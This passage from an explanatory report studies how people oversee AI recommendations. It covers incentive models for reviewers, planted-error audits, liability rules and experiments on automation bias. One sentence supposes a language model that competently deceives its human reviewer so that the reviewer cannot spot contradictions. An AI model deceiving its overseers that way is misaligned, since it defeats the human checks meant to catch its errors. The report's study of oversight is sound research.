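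For example, suppose that *B* = 100, *e* = 0.9, and becoming informed with probability *E* reduces the principal's payoff by 50*E*². The best choice of *E* is 1 − *αe*. If the agent's favourite project is also the principal's favourite 60% of the time (*α* = 0.6), and worthless to the principal otherwise, the principal becomes informed with probability 0.46. If the two agree 90% of the time, this falls to 0.19. The probability that the principal is uninformed and approves a project that serves only the agent is (1 − *E*) × *e* × (1 − *α*), which falls from about 19% to 7%. It would have fallen to about 5% if the principal had kept investigating as much as before. Better agreement is still a large improvement here, although laxer checking offsets some of it.

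Overload and urgency also move real authority to the agent, because the principal has a harder time investigating. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and thesis examiners who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve them. The refrigerator firm's directors could avoid this by studying foreign entry while the AI system is still working. That takes more of their time than starting from a finished report, but it gives them something to compare the report against.

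A board that knows too little to choose between options can still set conditions for approving one. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which the principal approves a project only after the agent discloses information showing that it is not the disastrous one. This works if the principal can verify the information. A board could verify a signed offer from a Polish seller, for example, but not more reasoning about why the seller is likely to agree.

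They also consider letting the agent go ahead while the principal keeps the right to reverse the project at a cost. The principal will reverse it only when the benefit exceeds that cost. If the refrigerator firm discovers after signing that the Polish acquisition would have been worth $30 million more than the Mexican factory, but leaving the contract would cost $50 million, it will keep building the factory. A human on the loop therefore protects the firm only from mistakes that cost more than reversing them, and strategic decisions are by definition expensive to reverse.

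In their model, an employee who is closely supervised expects to be overruled and so puts less effort into finding projects. There is little reason to expect this of an AI system, so a firm can check the system's work more closely than a person's. The employees who write its briefs could still lose interest if the board always overrules them.

### Checks in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, showed that the effect of adding a second reviewer to catch flaws the first may miss depends on how an organisation combines their judgements. In what they call a hierarchy, reviewers work in series and a project needs approval from all of them. In a polyarchy, they work in parallel and approval from any one is enough.

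Suppose 100 out of 1,000 options are flawed. Each reviewer catches 60% of flawed options and wrongly refuses 10% of sound ones.

| Arrangement | Flawed options approved | Sound options approved | Flawed share of approvals | Sound options lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0% |
| One check | 40 | 810 | 4.7% | 10% |
| Two independent checks in series | 16 | 729 | 2.1% | 19% |
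| Two independent checks in parallel | 64 | 891 | 6.7% | 1% |
| Two in series, second copies first | 40 | 810 | 4.7% | 10% |

A second check in series more than halves the share of approved options that are flawed, but nearly doubles the loss of sound ones. It stops 24 more flawed options and 81 more sound ones. Even if the reviewer's time were free, the second check would be worthwhile only if a flawed option did at least 3.4 times as much harm, on average, as a sound one did good. That may well be true of a military plan that could start a larger war, but it is less obvious for a firm whose home market is shrinking, because refusing every proposal can also harm the firm. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) also count the cost of the evaluations when working out how many reviewers an organisation should have and how many committee members should have to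 agree.

A second check adds nothing if the second reviewer copies the first, because the firm still has only one judgement. If the second reviewer copies in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, 3.5% of approved options are flawed, so even partial copying wastes much of the effort. Copying can be unintentional. Two directors who read the same AI-written summary may overlook the same borrowing assumption without speaking to each other.

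Even independent reviewers will miss the same kinds of flaw if they look for the same thing. Suppose 50 of the 100 flawed options contain false figures and the other 50 serve the wrong goal. An evidence check that catches 90% of the false figures but none of the wrong goals lets 55 flawed options through. Adding a second, independent evidence check lowers that number only to 50.5 on average. If the second check is instead a selection check that catches 90% of the wrong goals but no false figures, only 10 get through. On these numbers, a firm with time for two reviews should place them at different checkpoints.

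The two arrangements also suit different stages. Any reviewer should be able to add an idea at the option-set check, as in a polyarchy, because a sound idea that nobody puts forward may be lost for good. The danger at the commitment check is an expensive mistake, which is a reason to require every reviewer's approval.

### Why better AI can make checking harder to pay for

The 60% catch rate in the table assumes that reviewers try. Checking takes effort, and reviewers who almost never find an error have little reason to keep checking. In an earlier account summarised by Harvard D3, Dell'Acqua called this lapse "falling asleep at the wheel". Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School treat it as a problem of pay in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025).

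A simplified version needs only one line of algebra. An AI system's proposal is wrong with probability *p*. Checking it costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort and, if there is an error, finds it with probability *d*. The firm pays a reward *R* for each error the reviewer catches. The expected reward from checking is *p* × *d* × *R*, so a reviewer who cares only about money will check if this is at least *c*:

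*R* ≥ *c* / (*p* × *d*)

With *c* = $10 and *d* = 0.8, the reward must be at least $125 if the system is wrong 10% of the time and at least $1,250 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

At either error rate, the firm expects to pay $10 per proposal, because it pays the larger reward less often. Review becomes expensive when the firm can see whether the final answer was right but not whether the reviewer contributed to it. The firm then has to pay for every correct answer, including those the AI system got right by itself. Checking raises the chance of a correct answer by *p* × *d*, so *R* must be as large as before, but now the firm pays it on nearly every proposal.

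The next table adds a loss of $100,000 for each error that gets through. It assumes that the firm cannot fine reviewers for mistakes.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay per proposal | Expected loss from missed errors | Total with review | Total without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $123 | $2,000 | $2,123 | $10,000 |
| 3% | $417 | $414 | $600 | $1,014 | $3,000 |
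| 1.5% | $833 | $831 | $300 | $1,131 | $1,500 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $1,248 | $200 | $1,448 | $1,000 |

Halving the error rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the firm's total cost. At 1%, the firm does best to abandon review. Checking would still cost the reviewer only $10 and prevent an expected $800 of losses, but the firm has no cheap way to get the reviewer to do it. Without review, the firm's total cost is $1,000, slightly less than the best it could do with the 3% system. The total would be lower still if the firm could pay for checking directly.

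Bastani and Cachon likewise find that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A rational firm may respond by limiting its use of AI, by relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The researchers also find that oversight costs less when a system has predictable weaknesses. For example, if a system has a 1% error rate and all its errors fall in a tenth of cases that reviewers can recognise, the error rate in those cases is 10%. The firm can then review only those cases, with a reward of $125 instead of $1,250.

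*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any pay rule based only on the accuracy of the final answers, the required payment grows without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero. The proof covers bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. For the wider class of rules, the lower bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p* when reviewers are indifferent to risk. Going from a 10% to a 1% error rate multiplies the first bound by ten but only doubles the second, so a better rule than proportional pay might save a lot of money at realistic error rates.

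Their solution is to plant errors. In a random fraction *ρ* of cases, the firm replaces the AI system's answer with one it knows to be wrong, and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. In the simplified version, *ρ* replaces *p*. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of $250 is enough however accurate the AI system becomes, and the expected payment is $10 per case. The firm must know the right answers to these cases in advance, and reviewers must not be able to recognise a planted error without doing the check. The proof does not show how well this works with real reviewers, which is a question for trials.

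### When people decide how much to verify

Paying for correct answers treats review as a separate job, but often the same person decides whether to use AI and how closely to check it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to AI without checking, or hand it to AI and check the result. In the model, success matters to both the worker and the employer, but more to the employer.

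In their main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. By handing the task over unchecked, the worker therefore loses 1.4 in expected value from success but saves the effort of doing it. Workers who are poor at spotting errors will hand over any task that would take more than 1.4 in effort. The employer loses 2.6 and recovers only 30% of the effort saved, which is at most 1.5, so it ends up worse off.

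Now suppose the AI system improves to 70%. A worker who hands over the task loses only 0.7, so workers who value the saved effort at between 0.7 and 1.4 stop doing the task themselves. As a result, the better AI lowers their success rate from 75% to 70%, even though they judged its accuracy correctly and acted in their own interest. This particular harm disappears once the AI system outperforms the worker, because unchecked delegation then raises the success rate. How much it matters in late 2026 therefore depends on whether people are still better at the task.

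The change in behaviour is also abrupt. If a worker gains from handing over half the work, they gain more from handing over all of it, so a small improvement in AI can move them from fully manual work to full delegation. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a similar jump, in which people make a full effort until AI reliability passes a threshold, after which their effort drops suddenly and productivity can fall. A firm that reviews its procedures once a year could miss such a change, because behaviour before the threshold gives no warning.

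Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, compared with 36.8% for the AI system alone. In the model, this corresponds to the clinician catching only about 9% of the system's errors. They offer this as an illustration, not a test, but it suggests that the 60% and 80% catch rates in the examples above may be too high.

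Verification may also suffer when AI makes ordinary work easier. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI saves more effort on adequate work than on careful work. Suppose careful work takes effort that an analyst values at 30 and always produces a result worth 400 to the firm, while adequate work takes effort valued at 20 and succeeds 80% of the time. The analyst will work carefully only if the bonus for success is at least (30 − 20) / (1 − 0.8) = 50. The firm earns 350 from careful work and 300 from adequate work, so it pays for careful work.

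If AI lowers the two effort costs to 25 and 5, the required bonus doubles to 100. Careful work now earns the firm 300 and adequate work 315, so the firm chooses adequate work. Its profit falls from 350 to 315, even though AI made both kinds of work easier. The jobs that disappear in this model are those centred on judgement and verification, and a board would rely on analysts in these jobs at the evidence check.

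Reviewers also need to maintain their ability to find errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) assumes that people gain skill by dealing with AI failures and lose it when they are not engaged with the work. To keep their skill constant in this model, people must themselves work on a share of cases equal to *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*), where *π* is the AI failure rate, *φ* the speed of learning and *γ* the speed of forgetting. If people forget a tenth as fast as they learn, the share is 50% at a failure rate of 10% and 91% at a failure rate of 1%. Checking correct answers may also teach something, which would lower these shares, but they would still rise with AI reliability unless a correct answer taught as much as a failure.

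Selective review can save effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that the best policy in their setting automates cases in which the AI system is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. This policy requires many similar cases and a reliable confidence score. The refrigerator firm has only one decision to make, but it could apply the idea within the proposal by having people concentrate on the assumptions with the weakest evidence.

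### Who should bear the loss

Liability could give reviewers a reason to check without a bonus. Someone who must personally pay the full loss *L* from an error will check whenever *p* × *d* × *L* is at least *c*, which is exactly when checking is worth its cost. Liability also doesn't require the reviewer to prove afterwards who caught which error.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models an AI developer and an operator who uses the AI system's advice. The operator decides whether to undertake an activity that could harm outsiders, and can pay to double-check the advice first. Making the operator liable gives them the right incentives when deciding whether to check the advice and whether to go ahead, but gives the developer too little reason to invest in accuracy. Making the developer liable gives the developer more reason to invest, but also lets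 the operator shift the cost of harm to someone else.

The better rule depends on the technology. Operator liability is better only when checking is essential. Once AI is accurate enough not to need checking, developer liability is better because it raises accuracy further. Between these two cases, improvements in AI can do harm by ending supervision that is still worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues also examine a mixed rule under which operators escape liability if they supervised the system. Courts would then need to determine whether the supervision took place, and a signature on a form is poor evidence of that.

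An operator who overrates the AI system responds too weakly to liability. Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time but the operator believes the figure is 0.5%. With the earlier values for *c* and *d*, checking is worthwhile if an error costs more than $625, but the operator will check only if an error costs more than $2,500. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) finds that full user liability is best when users judge accuracy correctly, but sharing liability with the manufacturer can be better when they overestimate it. Sharing reduces the manufacturer's opportunity to profit from this overestimate and, under some conditions, also leads the user to put in more effort.

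Their model treats automation bias as a mistaken belief about accuracy, which may be too narrow. Skitka's participants followed their aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. If people do this out of habit or inattention, changing who is liable for errors may have less effect than the model predicts. Liability to outsiders is also only part of the problem for a firm choosing a market. If the Mexican factory fails, the firm's owners will bear most of the loss, and the directors who approved it will personally bear little.

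### Where the assumptions fail in strategic decisions

Almost all of these incentive models depend on someone finding out whether the advice was right. A panel of experts can settle this within days for a medical image, but nobody may ever settle it for a foreign factory. Suppose a proper examination of the proposal costs $50,000, the proposal has a 5% chance of a serious error, and the examination would find half of such errors. The simple formula gives a reward of $2 million. If there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will ever confirm an error, the reward rises to $10 million.

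A firm with hundreds of millions at stake might be willing to pay that, but it would not know whom to pay. If the board rejects the Mexican factory, nobody will learn whether it would have failed, so a correct override looks the same as a mistaken one. Paying directors for every refusal would encourage them to turn down sound proposals, while paying them only for successful projects would encourage them to approve risky ones and hope they succeed.

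The error rate is also unknown. A reviewer of thousands of X-rays can learn whether *p* is nearer 10% or 1% and adjust their effort accordingly, but the refrigerator firm enters too few countries to learn this. The sharp thresholds in the models then apply to what directors believe about the system, and a few impressive reports could change those beliefs.

A firm can respond by rewarding the checking instead of the outcome. When Huang and colleagues add a reward for observable verification, more workers verify and fewer do worse work than they did without AI. This fits the McCombs guide's advice to judge a strategic decision by what went into it. But a reviewer can produce the record of a check without doing the thinking. This is more difficult if the firm asks for something that is hard to produce without thinking, such as the original source of a market figure or an option that the AI system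 did not list.

A firm can also use planted errors at some checkpoints without waiting for the outcome. At the evidence check, it can alter a market figure whose true value it knows, and correct it before the board votes. At the option-set check, it could remove an option that its own experts consider strong and see whether anyone asks for it. It cannot do the same at the selection check, because it would need to know the right choice already in order to plant a wrong one.

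## Laboratory experiments on people judging AI recommendations

The last section's examples used invented catch rates of 60% and 80%. Laboratory experiments can measure real ones, at least for small decisions. A researcher chooses questions with known answers, gives participants advice that is sometimes wrong, and records when they follow it. For comparison, another group answers without advice, or the same people answer once before they see it. In better designs, the researcher also records how the AI system performs alone, because people with AI advice can do better than people without it and still do worse than the system.

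### Telling good advice from bad

Participants can follow or reject advice that is right or wrong, so each response has one of four results. Counting only one kind of mistake is a poor measure of skill, because a participant who rejects all advice will never follow a wrong suggestion.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct approval | False rejection |
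| Advice is wrong | False approval | Productive override |

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, separates two influences on these results: how well a reviewer can tell right advice from wrong, and how readily the reviewer accepts advice in general. It assumes that each piece of advice makes an impression of some strength, that right advice makes a stronger impression on average, and that the reviewer accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. If *H* is the share of right advice that the reviewer accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice, the ability to tell them apart is

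*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

A reviewer who accepts 90% of sound options and 40% of flawed ones, as in the last section's table, has a *d*′ of about 1.5. After a stern warning about AI errors, the same reviewer might raise the threshold for accepting an option. The reviewer might then catch 84% of flawed options instead of 60%, but would also refuse 29% of sound ones instead of 10%, and *d*′ would still be about 1.5. To catch more flawed options without refusing more sound ones, the reviewer needs a higher *d*′, which may take better evidence, more knowledge or more time.

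The same figures show when a reviewer improves on an AI system. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so rejecting the system's answer means giving the other one. If the system is right 75% of the time, this reviewer raises accuracy to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 82.5%. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 88.5%. The reviewer improves accuracy only when the system is right less than about 86% of the time. With the 95% system, the most accurate threshold for someone of this ability is so lenient that it catches only about 13% of wrong answers and raises accuracy only to 95.3%. A stricter threshold may still be better if approving a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

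### Cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a suggestion then appeared, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The suggestion came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly set whether the suggestion was right, so the results do not depend on the quality of any real AI model.

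The main analysis used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check a suggestion against the guide. Across the rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% and the cadets in 3.9%. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The real gap may be wider, because only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to a wrong one. Cadets probably started with the right answer more often, since they had scored 77% in practice and the public 52%.

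Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. That figure is probably far too high. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so the groups would have had to reject it roughly nine times in ten when it was right. Going by their practice scores, cadets would already have had the right answer in most of these rounds, with no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted them as rejecting advice they agreed with. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer.

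It is therefore unclear whether the cadets had a higher *d*′ or a stricter threshold. They changed their answers only about 60% as often as the public did, which suggests that a stricter threshold was at least part of the difference. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI system or a person. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory, a tested system usually deserves more trust. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not improve anyone's answers.

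The comparison cannot show that military education made the difference either, because the groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were volunteers, included more men (72%, compared with 43% of the public), and were better at the task to begin with. Participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

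Other descriptions of an adviser may matter more. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which more than 1,200 managers caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. They also held the AI more accountable for errors and individual people less.

### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

The cadets had seconds to decide and could consult only a guide, whereas a board has weeks and can look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether looking things up helps. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. OpenAI's GPT-4 had answered 36 correctly. Participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

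For each question, participants gave a probability for each possible answer, then revised their probabilities after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools and gave final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did about 16 hours of research each, but on average they were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answer every time, which would have scored 75%.

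Participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad, since their confidence in GPT-4 rose less after their research when it was wrong. On average, though, they still became more confident in its wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer after research finds nothing wrong with it. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. If the research finds no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. A careful reviewer will therefore become more confident in seven out of ten wrong answers. Confidence in the other three will drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from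 75% to 57%. In the experiment the average rose, which suggests that participants overestimated how likely their research was to expose a mistake.

Their own explanations fit this. One wrote about a wrong answer, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Several took finding no direct contradiction as confirmation. GPT-4's research questions were of limited help, because subject experts thought only 39% of them would lead a layperson towards the right answer. In the refrigerator firm, the equivalent would be a director who spends a day reading about Mexico, finds nothing against the factory, and votes for it with more conviction. The director would have been unlikely to learn from that reading that the 14.2% return rests on one old survey.

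Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a preliminary experiment in the extended version of the paper, in which 192 people each discussed four questions with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly. People who only talked to it scored 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%. This difference could be due to chance, but the second group did significantly better on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

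In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although GPT-3.5's direct answer had been wrong. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had given the participant the right answer. In 40 others, participants had noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions may work less well on newer models, which could be consistently wrong, and it would fail against a model that was competently deceiving the reviewer.

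Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic experiment from 2022 by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who got the answer right had sent the model fewer messages. This suggests that participants may have answered themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. The evidence that participants used it is indirect, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes.

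The confirmation-bias experiments tested only simple forms of help, on non-experts, with models that are now very old. Other arrangements may do better. For example, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4–10% more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after advice from a single one.

### When people and AI do better together

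The largest summaries of such experiments compare people who have AI advice with people alone, and with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI system. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the people or the AI system alone.

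The shortfall depended on whether people or the AI system did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI system did better, the combination did worse than the system by 0.54. One of the included papers used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. In over 95% of the pooled cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are mostly about human review.

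This pattern matches the earlier arithmetic. Reviewers with a fixed ability to tell good advice from bad improve the results of a weak system but worsen those of a strong one, unless they become more lenient as the system improves. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the machine.

Their second standard is demanding. Researchers learn whether the people or the AI did better only after the experiment, and taking the higher of two noisy scores sets the standard slightly too high. The refrigerator firm would have to decide beforehand whether its directors or its AI system are better at choosing foreign markets, with no record of how well either has done.

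Choosing from a fixed set of answers also gave worse results (−0.27) than creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19, which could be chance). This is a weak reason for a firm to involve people in drafting the options instead of only choosing among them, because the creation tasks supplied only 34 of the 370 results, and the 1999 control experiment described earlier found that generating options jointly made performance worse.

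Most of these experiments predate generative AI. The same researchers have since built a self-updating version of their analysis, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the figures. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results as of October 2026, from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The 0.35 shortfall is based on only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results on both comparisons were better in experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of the task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

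An AI model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. It agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude a paper after reading it, and found no errors in the extracted figures. AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to be published, so many of its experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. If newer models are better than people at more tasks, the shortfall could grow.

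### Explanations people prefer not to see

All of these experiments assume that reviewers want to know whether the advice is sound. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested that assumption with real money. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and allocated $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI system had rated a higher risk. Many could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. In the study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan planned to recruit 2,500 participants and give half of them a bonus that depended on repayment and the other half a bonus that did not.

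Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants in a lending experiment chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see its explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction and less willing to see the explanation than those with a fixed bonus. When they knew the explanation might involve race and gender, they were about ten percentage points more likely than the fixed-bonus group to skip it. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary of the study, reports a gap of 8.8 points. The gap nearly disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, so participants were probably avoiding an uncomfortable fact rather than extra reading.

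In the loan experiment, participants who learned that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-White were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation than those who didn't know. Whether these overrides were productive depends on the lender's goal. They might cost the lender money, but they would be right if it wanted to treat borrowers equally. The loan decisions therefore have no single correct answer, unlike the aircraft and legal questions, and in this respect they are closer to strategic decisions.

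It also complicates the idea of paying reviewers for results. In the last section's models, people investigate more when they have a larger stake in the outcome. Chan's participants with a stake in repayment wanted more information about the risk but less about why the system reached its conclusion. A director whose bonus depends on foreign revenue might study the forecast for Mexico closely and still prefer not to know that the low costs depend on conditions the owners would object to.

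In Chan's second experiment, fairness was not at issue, and participants neglected explanations for a different reason. An AI system rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether this was the reason. The researchers then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years in full-time study. This made the explanation more useful, because participants could correct a rating based on the employment gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, though it rose by 23.7% when the researchers explained this reasoning to them.

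This matters to a board because directors often know things that the AI system does not. Suppose a director knows that refrigerator sales in Poland were low last year only because a fire closed a large distributor. That knowledge should change the ranking only if the system's low score for Poland relies on last year's sales. To find out, the director has to ask what the score is based on, and Chan's participants undervalued this kind of question.

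### Judgements that change between sessions

When there is no right answer to check against, researchers can at least test whether reviewers judge the same idea consistently. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own field on two occasions, usually a few weeks apart. A language model wrote six of the ideas, and the seventh was a human-written idea that appeared both times without warning. Participants gave each idea nine scores each time, for a total of 7,938 scores.

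The scores for the repeated idea were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The typical error in a single overall score was about 1.6 points out of 10. With errors of this size, a researcher who scored two ideas on separate occasions would rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time if one were really one point better. This makes any selection check that depends on a narrow difference in scores less reliable, although reviewers may be more consistent when they compare options side by side.

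The study's data don't fully support its title. Scores for the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points, but this could be chance, so the evidence for unstable judgement is stronger than the evidence for drift in one direction. Only 1,134 of the 7,938 scores are for the repeated idea. The researchers gave originality, feasibility and the other criteria about the same weight both times.

Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of scores to tune the AI system that selected ideas for the second round. The tuned system agreed better with the first-round scores, but its apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's scores. A firm that tunes an AI system to its directors' past votes could likewise mistake a change in the directors' mood for an improvement in the proposals.

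### What a single session misses

Using AI also changes reviewers. They may come to trust it too much, stop noticing its warnings, or learn where it goes wrong. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects.

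Suppose reviewers who have never used an AI system judge 80% of cases correctly. On their first day with the system they judge 88% correctly, so the *immediate effect* is +8 percentage points. After six months with it they judge 82% correctly, so the *habituation effect* is −6. The *global effect*, which compares constant use with no use, is the sum of the two, or +2. If the system then goes down for a day and they judge only 74% correctly, the *skilling effect* is −6, because they now do worse without the system than people who never had it. A one-session experiment would measure only the immediate effect.

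If an experiment randomly switches the advice on and off for the same person, then after the first few cases the advice has already affected that person, and their decisions without it no longer show what an unassisted person would do. Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving some people the system throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. They tested this design with simulations and did not measure habituation in real reviewers. Their mathematics also assumes yes-or-no decisions and a system that stays the same during the trial, but firms often replace their language models.

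A board that enters a new country every few years makes such decisions too rarely to get used to AI through them, but its members may get used to it through everyday work. A director who has read hundreds of accurate AI summaries of routine reports could trust the AI forecasts in the Mexican proposal just as much, although accurate summaries are little evidence that AI can forecast results for a factory that has not been built. None of the experiments above tests whether trust carries over in this way.

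### From short tasks to strategic choices

The laboratory tasks most resemble the evidence check. Someone could look up the answer to a contract law question or the size of the Mexican refrigerator market, and in both cases the reviewer has already seen the AI's answer. There is little reason to think directors working outside their field would do much better than Recchia's freelancers if they only searched the web for reassurance. They might do better with a more specific task, such as finding the original source of one figure.

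The experiments provide almost no evidence about the option-set check. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, or chose between two answers to a legal question, and they earned no points for proposing a third possibility. They also worked alone, while directors can challenge one another or defer to whoever speaks first.

Directors may judge AI recommendations better than the participants did. The researchers chose questions on which participants would know little, whereas the refrigerator firm's directors know their engineers, their lenders and what the owners want. The 2024 meta-analysis found that people improved on AI systems in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, and judging whether a plan suits the owners may be such a task. For factual errors, the results could plausibly be a best case for human review, because people who cannot catch errors when a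 right answer exists should do even worse when none does.

The firm still could not calculate its board's *d*′, which would require a few dozen past proposals, each reliably labeled as sound or flawed.

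## A field experiment on screening proposals with AI advice

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects that use technology to address social problems. In 2024 it received over 2,200 applications, more than its staff could comfortably read. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment from that spring on whether advice from a language model would help with the first round of screening. In total, 228 people made 3,002 decisions about 48 real submissions, or about 63 per submission. Judges separately rated all 48, so the researchers could look for good proposals that screeners had rejected.

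### The submissions, the advice and the screeners

The researchers drew the 48 submissions at random from 531 entries to a competition on fairer access to health care. Screeners had to reject a submission that failed any of five criteria. MIT Solve's staff considered three criteria objective: whether the project had at least a prototype, whether it addressed the competition's question, and whether it relied on technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

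GPT-4 assessed every submission on each criterion, after seeing one example from the previous year that had passed and one that had failed. It wrote a rationale of about 200 words and gave a probability that the submission met the criterion. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail. They acknowledge this threshold was somewhat arbitrary, but MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. GPT-4 recommended 20 submissions and rejected 28 (11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones).

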